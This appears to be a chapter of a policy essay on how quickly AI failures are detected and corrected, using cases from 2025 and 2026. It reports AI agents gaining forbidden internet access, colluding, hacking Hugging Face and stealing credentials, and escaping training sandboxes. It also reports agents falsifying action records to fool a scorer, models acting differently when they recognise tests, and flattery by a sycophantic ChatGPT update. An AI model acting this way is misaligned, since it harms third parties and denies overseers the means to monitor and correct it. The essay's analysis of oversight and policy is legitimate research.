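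## How quickly AI failures have been seen and undone since 2025

In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, getting onto the internet despite a company ban. OpenAI did not grasp how serious this was until 20 July, after its agents had broken into another company. The three views of AI lead to different predictions about such cases. If AI's errors are correctable, we would expect developers to find failures while they are small and undo them. If harm builds without a clear signal, we would expect developers to miss much of it. The one-shot argument predicts little about failures that people survive, so any record of such failures is limited as evidence.

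### A fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI corrected in five days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

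OpenAI also had a warning before the release, because some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. A small trial fits the Brainard principle, but this one measured users' approval. People often approve of flattery, so their approval was a bad surrogate endpoint, much as HDL cholesterol was for heart attacks. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

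The public release worked better as a test because many people saw the change at once and could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. They complained, and OpenAI responded publicly on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). If OpenAI had made the same change in twelve small steps over a year, each step might have passed the same tests, and users would have had no sudden difference to complain about. Similarly, researchers could detect the effects of sugar on British babies because rationing ended fairly abruptly.

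### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

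According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, agents in training had found a way onto the internet by 26 May and were leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. A team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it went down. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store, so they took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

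On 16 July Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. Two days later another alert led OpenAI's staff to files that agents had stored outside the company, which included login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

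The feedback lag was nine days if we count from the start of the break-in, but 55 days if we count from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the store. OpenAI's staff saw several of the early signs of trouble, so the feedback loop failed mainly because they didn't recognize what the signs meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs and that anyone could have foreseen the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

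OpenAI had a tool that might have caught the attack, but it had not used it in the tests. The tool is part of a coding product OpenAI sells, in which a second model can review risky actions before the first one takes them. After the attack, staff ran this reviewer on some of the agents' records, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's other monitoring had focused on the work that seemed riskiest and did not cover every training run or test that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

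METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident, and Redwood Research sent one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. They and OpenAI agreed to leave out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full search for the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer may therefore detect a failure weeks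 or months before it understands the cause.

### How the delays compare with the growth of AI's abilities

In other cases the public waited longer to find out. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had committed similar breaches during tests in May. Meta has also reported that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

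On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another of its agents escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for two hours until staff stepped in.

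| Failure | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | Users within days; OpenAI's statement on 29 April | Restored the old version by about 29 April |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Stopped some tests and paused riskier training |
| Gemini's test breaches | May 2026 | By September | September | Confirmed the breaches |
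| Medicare portal access | 18 June 2026 | By 10 September | 10 September | Informed the government |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Shut down the test and locked away the model |
| Escape at OpenAI | 20 September 2026 | Within minutes, according to California | By 25 September | Stopped the run after two hours, then paused training |

These delays look short compared with those in diet and similar to those in monetary policy, but AI systems also change during the delay. METR measures their abilities by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute,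 gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time.

With a steady doubling time, task length grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The next table applies this to the time between each failure and its disclosure. It gives a range where only the month is known.

| Delay | Days | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if doubling takes 128 days |
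|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o release to OpenAI's statement | 5 | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| Start of the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's disclosure | 10 | 1.08 times | 1.06 times |
| Agents' internet access in May to the same disclosure | 56 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Medicare portal access to the government learning of it | 84 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's first breach to disclosure | 91–120 | 2.0–2.5 times | 1.6–1.9 times |
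| Gemini breaches to confirmation | 93–152 | 2.1–3.3 times | 1.7–2.3 times |

By the time outsiders learned of the slower cases, the best models could do tasks perhaps twice as long as when the failure happened. Central banks also get news late, but the economy does not change as much in the meantime. A regulator who responded to one of these disclosures would partly be writing rules for models that companies had already replaced. Legal action takes longer still. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, which is long enough for task length to double once on the slower estimate.

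The length of the tasks a model can do is only a rough guide to its danger, since a model that can do longer tasks may also be better behaved. It matters more whether the lessons from the older model still apply to the newer one, and the longer the delay, the more developers have to judge this without evidence.

### The failures missing from the table

The table contains only failures that somebody found, which makes feedback look faster than it is. Suppose one failure happens each month, and developers notice half within a week and the other half after two years. After a year there have been twelve failures, but the table lists only the six that developers noticed quickly. Anyone who averaged those six would conclude that developers find AI failures within a week.

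California's lawsuit gives some idea of how many AI failures are missing from the public record. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those cases public. The article explains that these were incidents the company reported itself, not 80 successful attacks. The total is higher than the number outside researchers had found. OpenAI told NPR that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to KPBS. If OpenAI is right, other companies probably have unpublished cases too.

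How many failures a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Since July OpenAI has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of old records, which it warned could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported. A rise in reported failures may therefore mean that models are getting worse or that developers have started to check. Statistics offices avoid this problem by collecting prices the same way every month, whether or not anyone suspects inflation.

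### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas the price of bread does not change because a statistician records it. Governments can still falsify a price index, as Argentina's did for years after 2007.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason from written rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in 26 kinds of test. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. A model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning was altered so that it treated the situation as a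 test, and more when it was made to treat the situation as real. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model could often tell the two apart, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

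Anthropic tried suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, a kind of check that one commenter on Yudkowsky's post had hoped for. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers found patterns inside the model that corresponded to this suspicion and weakened them. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that tests of the unaltered model had made it look somewhat safer than it was. The method is promising because it lets researchers estimate the size of this error, but they can suppress only the patterns they have found.

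The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were being tested and also tried to change the results. They thought an automated scorer would check the record of their actions for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify that record. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. All of these were small trials and easy to spot, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI also found that the agents described their deceptions very openly in their written reasoning, which makes this kind of tampering easier to catch as long as models keep doing so.

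The three investigators had too much material to read without AI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This was similar to a central bank using its own price index to check that index. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and uncritically accepting the attackers' point of view. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

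### Tests that run out of difficulty

A price index can record inflation of 2 per cent or 2,000 per cent, but a test of ability stops being informative once a model can do nearly everything in it. METR's method estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, so it needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimated length lies beyond them, and a small change in the results or the assumptions changes the estimate a lot.

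METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Comparing delays with doubling times therefore assumes that the trend has continued beyond the range METR can measure well.

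Longer tests would help for a while. At either of the two doubling times, 16 hours would grow to a working month of about 167 hours in ten to fourteen months. Test designers would by then need tasks that take a skilled person a month, and would have to pay several people to do each one to time it. Preparing such a test could take up much of the time before models outgrow it.

Harder tests also tend to contain more mistakes. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, which fits the investigators' view that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. Flawed tests normally only give wrong results, but here the designers' failure to check whether the tasks were possible helped to cause the most serious incident on record.

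### What the companies paused and withdrew

After the attack, OpenAI stopped the test and cut the agents' connections to the internet. By 23 July it had shut down the family of experimental models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, another reason for the pause was early evidence that the coming GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

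During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The escape happened 23 days later, on 20 September.

OpenAI then paused again. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. California counts five days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The two counts seem to start from different dates, since the escape was on 20 September and OpenAI announced the wider pause on the 25th.

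Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It also barred internet access. According to The Tribune, OpenAI had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide their activity from its monitoring. This is only modest assurance, because the agents in July had worked for days on hard problems.

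OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to restart training, and it told the public on 23 October, 22 days after restarting. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had announced that an earlier trial review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

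Anthropic also paused some of its work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies can stop some of their most valuable work when they see a reason to. OpenAI said the security work after the attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But its two pauses lasted only between about a twelfth and a sixth of a doubling time. That gave the company time to repair its own systems, but it gave governments hardly any time to write rules and researchers hardly any time to learn how the next generation of models might behave.

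OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a model is the easiest correction, since no customer depends on the model yet and the company can still release it later. In November Inc. Russia reported that the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not connected any delay to the incidents. That month OpenAI also announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would study its internal models, training data and monitoring. Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

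### What nobody could undo

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time that nobody could have rolled back the update if OpenAI had published the model for others to copy.

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already saved and shared them. Meta could correct later versions but not the copies on other people's computers.

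A safeguard built into published weights may not last either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2, a later Meta model, for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A company that discovers a dangerous ability after publication can therefore warn people but cannot force them to update. Publication also has benefits, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but a company can only postpone it, not reverse it, as with building on Arrow and Fisher's wild land.

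A developer could also lose control of a model without deciding to publish it. In July OpenAI could find and lock away the models responsible because, as far as anyone has reported, no copies had left its systems. By then, agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems. If they or a thief had copied the weights elsewhere, OpenAI would have lost control, as Meta did, of a model much better at hacking than Meta's.

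Stopping a model also does nothing for people it has already harmed. OpenAI's agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code collections and put some private data where the public could reach it. Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords, but it could not take back any private data that people had already seen. According to Infobae, California alleges that the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. Still, the damage to customers seems to have been limited. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with hacking tests.

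If a chatbot contributes to a person's death, no later correction to the model can reverse it. *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (Idaho Business Review, 2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 later sued OpenAI. He died before the sycophantic update, so the update did not cause his death, and a court has yet to decide what part ChatGPT played.

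### What the record supports

These cases support the view that people can correct AI's errors as they go. All the failures in the table were survivable, and developers could usually stop the behaviour within days of understanding it. Detection also improved. OpenAI took 55 days to understand what followed from its agents' escape in May, but it noticed the September escape within minutes, if California's account is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of learning.

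But several corrections came only after outsiders had been harmed, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to discover that it had caused the most serious harm. Its staff had also seen agents misbehaving in June and let them continue. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and argues that society should become more resilient to AI, much as it made driving safer with better roads and seat belts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The comparison supports Wildavsky's preference for resilience, though the people who bear the harm from errors did not agree to the test. The mistakes of 2026 were fairly small, as Goodin required for trial and error, but people were often slow to recognise and correct them.

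We can learn much less from the record about gradual disempowerment, because every case in it concerns an identifiable system that did something plainly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues fear harm from systems that work as intended, which would never appear on a list of failures. The closest case is OpenAI's sycophantic update, in which users preferred the harmful version and it also did better on the company's measurements. OpenAI noticed the problem because the change was sudden. That gives a little support to the view that people can miss slower changes, but a single case cannot show how many they have missed.

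Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Others could take the same attack as proof that warnings arrive in time. Neither reading follows from the fact that everyone survived, because people who think AI's errors will stay correctable and people who accept the one-shot argument both expect survivable failures now. The second group expects them because it thinks today's systems are too weak to defeat everyone. If both sides were certain that any failure in 2026 would be survivable, somebody who gave the two views equal odds before July should still give them equal odds afterwards, no matter how many more survivable failures followed.

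Evidence can change those odds only if the two sides expected different things. Yudkowsky and his critics do disagree about whether a correction still works on the next system. Suppose the optimists gave a 30 per cent chance that agents would escape again within two months of OpenAI's repairs, and the pessimists gave 60 per cent. The escape in September would then double the odds in the pessimists' favour. If the optimists had also given a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would catch the next escape within minutes, and the pessimists 30 per cent, its quick detection would return the odds to their starting point. These percentages are invented, because neither side published forecasts that anyone could check.

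## Which hedging and revision practices carry over to AI policy

Governments and companies have to decide how to handle AI without forecasts of that kind. They can still borrow practices from central banks and dietary authorities if they check what conditions each practice requires. Several work only if people notice an error and survive it. Others require a reliable early warning, and people can use a few before anything has gone wrong.

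### Small steps, waiting and scheduled reviews

AI companies already follow a version of the Brainard principle when they give a new model to a few users first. But a central bank chooses the exact size of its step, whereas an AI company chooses only how many people may use a model. The company learns how capable the model is after training it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below only six months earlier.

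If AI's errors can be corrected, an unexpectedly large step does little harm, because the company can still hold back the release. If one error could be irreversible, the dangerous step may be the training run or the first use inside the company, and a slow release doesn't make either smaller. If harm builds gradually, small steps may even help hide it. Users noticed OpenAI's sycophantic update because the change was sudden.

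Waiting for more data works when the data will arrive whether or not anyone takes the risk. When the Fed had to go without a price report in 2025, it knew the date of the next one. Evidence about AI has no such schedule, so whoever orders a pause also has to decide what to find out and who will do the work. OpenAI partly did this in August, when it kept its largest training run on hold and continued with smaller ones. For people who fear a single irreversible error, researchers would also have to use the pause to develop a better theory of what makes a very capable system safe. For those who fear gradual harm, a pause is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to measure how much influence people still have.

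Scheduled reviews force an authority to re-examine a policy even when nobody is complaining, but the usual intervals are too long for AI. The International AI Safety Report, the expert survey that described the "evidence dilemma", first appeared in full in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. The tasks that AI can do become between 7 and 17 times longer in a year, based on the two estimates of how fast task length doubles. The experts therefore published two shorter updates before the second full report in February 2026, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their risks and one in November on safeguards. These updates gave readers newer information, but they did not repeat the same measurements the way a monthly price index does for a central bank.

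Companies can revise their own rules faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what protections the company should have as its models become more capable. Its changelog shows that the first revision took 13 months. In 2026 the company issued version 3.0 on 24 February and version 3.4 on 8 July, an average of one revision every 34 days, which is more often than the Fed's committee meets. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop policies of this kind and later joined Anthropic, argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) that companies should move quickly, putting out early versions of their safety practices and improving them as they do with their products.

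Legislators revise rules more slowly. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Eight months is quick for a change in European law, but the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled two or three times in that time.

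The EU revised its timetable before the duties had applied to anyone, so it had not learned whether they prevent harm. The same amendment banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and gave companies until December 2026 to comply. Legislators can act quickly on this kind of harm because it has identifiable victims.

Policy can be revised faster if a regulator can change the details without a new law. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the amount of computing power above which a model faces extra duties. Bommasani and colleagues recommend also letting regulators replace the measure itself if it stops being a good guide. Scheduled reviews matter most when harm builds slowly, because a gradual change won't prompt an emergency meeting. They can reveal such a change only if somebody collects the same indicators each time.

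### Trying different policies in different places

A government that doesn't know which policy is best can try more than one. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates this with an invented disease called x-pox, which is always fatal if untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but they don't know which one, and giving both to the same patient is fatal. If they give everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If they give each treatment to half the patients, half are certain to survive. If a second wave follows, the doctors will know which treatment works and can save everyone in it. Manski calls this approach adaptive diversification.

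He also gives a rule for how many people should get a new policy. Suppose the old policy has a known result W, and the new one could turn out anywhere between a worst result L and a best result U. A share d of the population gets the new policy. Manski measures "regret", the gap between the actual result and the best one available. The regret is (1 − d)(U − W) if the new policy turns out as well as possible, because too few people got it. It is d(W − L) if the policy turns out as badly as possible. The larger of the two is as small as it can be when they are equal, which gives

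d = (U − W) / (U − L)

In his example, pupils in a school district complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school. Under a new summer programme, the average could be anywhere from zero to four, so the district should begin by giving the programme to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent, of pupils. After a year, 90 per cent of those pupils have passed their first grade. The programme's average must therefore lie between 0.9 and 3.9 grades, and the share of pupils given the programme rises to 40 per cent. The share rises to 50 and then 70 per cent over the next two years, and to 100 per cent once the final average is known to be 3.1.

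Manski's rule doesn't require probabilities, and it doesn't require any group of pupils to accept a worse choice for the benefit of later groups. But it uses the real outcome instead of a surrogate, so evaluating four years of school takes four years, and evaluating a diet might take forty.

It can also fail completely when harm spreads. In the earlier example, a technology brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 100, and doing nothing brings zero. If each person's loss depends only on whether that person adopts the technology, Manski's rule gives it to 10/110, or about 9 per cent, of the population. But if a failure anywhere causes the full loss of 100 for society, any adoption risks a regret of 100, while adopting nothing risks only 10, so the best share is zero. Manski makes a related point about climate policy, where countries can adopt different rules on carbon emissions but all live with the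 resulting climate.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, found that mixed policies remain the best choice in many problems where one person's treatment affects others. In the AI example, the case for a mixed policy depends on whether the damage grows with the number of adopters or occurs in full with the first.

American states already have different AI policies. Utah makes many chatbots disclose that they are not human, and Colorado passed a law requiring developers to take care that their systems do not discriminate. Researchers could learn from these differences because the people affected mostly live in the state that made the rule. Bommasani and colleagues welcome this variety but also want states to harmonise their rules, to spare companies the cost of following many different sets. Harmonisation would leave researchers with fewer differences to compare.

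State rules on training frontier models are a much poorer experiment. A model trained in one state can break into computers in any other, and an irreversible error would end the experiment for everyone. On the gradual view, a region that limited its use of AI would provide only an imprecise comparison, but it could keep people who know how to run a hospital or a court without AI, and other regions might need them later.

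### Tests that stand in for a disaster

Dangerous-capability tests are surrogate endpoints for AI. They measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, so that policymakers can act before the harm occurs. Karnofsky describes the ideal test for biological weapons, which would be too dangerous to run, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Researchers would give novices basic equipment, some time and money, and an AI model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of novices who had no model.

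Researchers use substitutes for making a weapon. They can ask volunteers to do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert act as a future AI and advise novices online, to learn which steps people need most help with. More often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is quick and cheap but very different from making a weapon.

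A model that fails the easy tests probably cannot coach a novice through the whole task, but one that passes may still lack the ability that matters. As models improve, more of them pass, so the easy tests no longer provide reassurance. A model may also do better outside the test if it has other tools or further training, or worse if it had memorised the answers. Drug trials showed that LDL cholesterol was a good guide to heart attacks and that HDL was not. Weapons tests cannot be checked in this way because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

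Hacking tests are much closer to the harm they stand in for, because a working attack on real software is already a large part of that harm. Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had known about. A successful attack in a test does not show whether a model would attack without being told to, but on that question the Hugging Face break-in gave testers a real case to compare with their results.

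If AI's errors are survivable, people will gradually learn from incidents which tests to trust. Nobody could use incidents to check a test for the ability to take over the world, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly on it. For gradual disempowerment, there may be no dangerous ability to test for, since the harm could come from AI doing ordinary work well.

### Promises tied to a warning sign

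A trigger commitment is a promise to act on the result of such a test. In the form Karnofsky recommends, a company commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company could release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) lists six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

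A promise to adopt safeguards if a dangerous capability appears is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to it. Those who expect the capability soon believe the safeguards will take effect soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

An AI company has to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. If ability doubles every T days and the company tests every t days, it should set its trigger below the danger level by a factor of at least 2^(t/T). Nobody knows where the danger level is, but suppose it begins when a model can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days and a test every six months, the factor is about 4, so the company should act at about 10 hours. If it tests every three months, it can wait until about 20 hours.

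Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments suit large, distinct disasters better than harms that build up over many small incidents. That makes them a poor fit for most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Where a single error could be irreversible, the commitments help only if a warning sign appears before the error and somebody acts on it. Both conditions became harder to meet in 2026.

OpenAI's policy defines a model as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The company announced on 1 September that Astra met this definition and released the model two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

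OpenAI had responded to its own trigger. It had delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, added monitoring that could stop a task automatically, and trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

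But the promise was stricter on its face in 2024. The policy Karnofsky described that year let OpenAI continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or lower after accounting for safeguards. By 2026, OpenAI could sell a critical model if it believed that safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Both versions allow safeguards to count, so the release may have been consistent with either. Under both, OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests, built the safeguards and decided whether they were good enough, whereas a bank does not grade its own stress test.

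Feedback after release also tends to reveal overly strict safeguards sooner than weak ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Customers will complain about these interruptions every day, and OpenAI plans to adjust the safeguards to reduce them. If the safeguards are too weak, the company may not find out until an attack succeeds. A firm that responds to the feedback it gets will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards.

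The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published plans and risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine.

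thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every company's promises as worthless. Karnofsky had foreseen the problem in 2024. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing for large profits, and suggested an escape clause for use when a less careful rival was about to pull ahead. Such a clause is more honest than a promise that a company later withdraws. It also releases the company in exactly the situation that made people want the promise. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would only have handed the lead to somebody else, but in that case the pledge never offered the protection that it seemed to.

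Central banks have an easier time keeping promises because no competitor issues their currency. AI companies do have competitors, so the law would have to hold them to their promises. GovAI notes that company policies have already served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them revise the framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

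*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a different check, which is to ask what commitments people would have made in 2020. It suggests that they would have promised to pause if an AI deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. AI models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. This check is useful for guarding against moving a threshold whenever a model reaches it. But people have also learned since 2020 what such behaviour looks like in practice, and some old triggers would have been badly placed, such as a permanent rule based on OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone who drops a trigger should at least have to explain what they learned that justified dropping it.

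### Practices that don't wait for an error

An authority can consult rival theories before anything has gone wrong, as Manski (2026) recommends for climate policy in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has shown which is best. Researchers often average the forecasts, partly because the average has fitted past temperatures better than the typical single model. Manski points out that this advantage can follow from simple algebra, and that a good fit to the past does not prove skill at predicting the future. He would keep every credible model and choose the policy with the smallest regret across all of them.

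The same method works for theories of AI. The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | Result if errors are correctable | Result if one error is final | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Build slowly, with checks | 7 | −20 | 20 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 10 |
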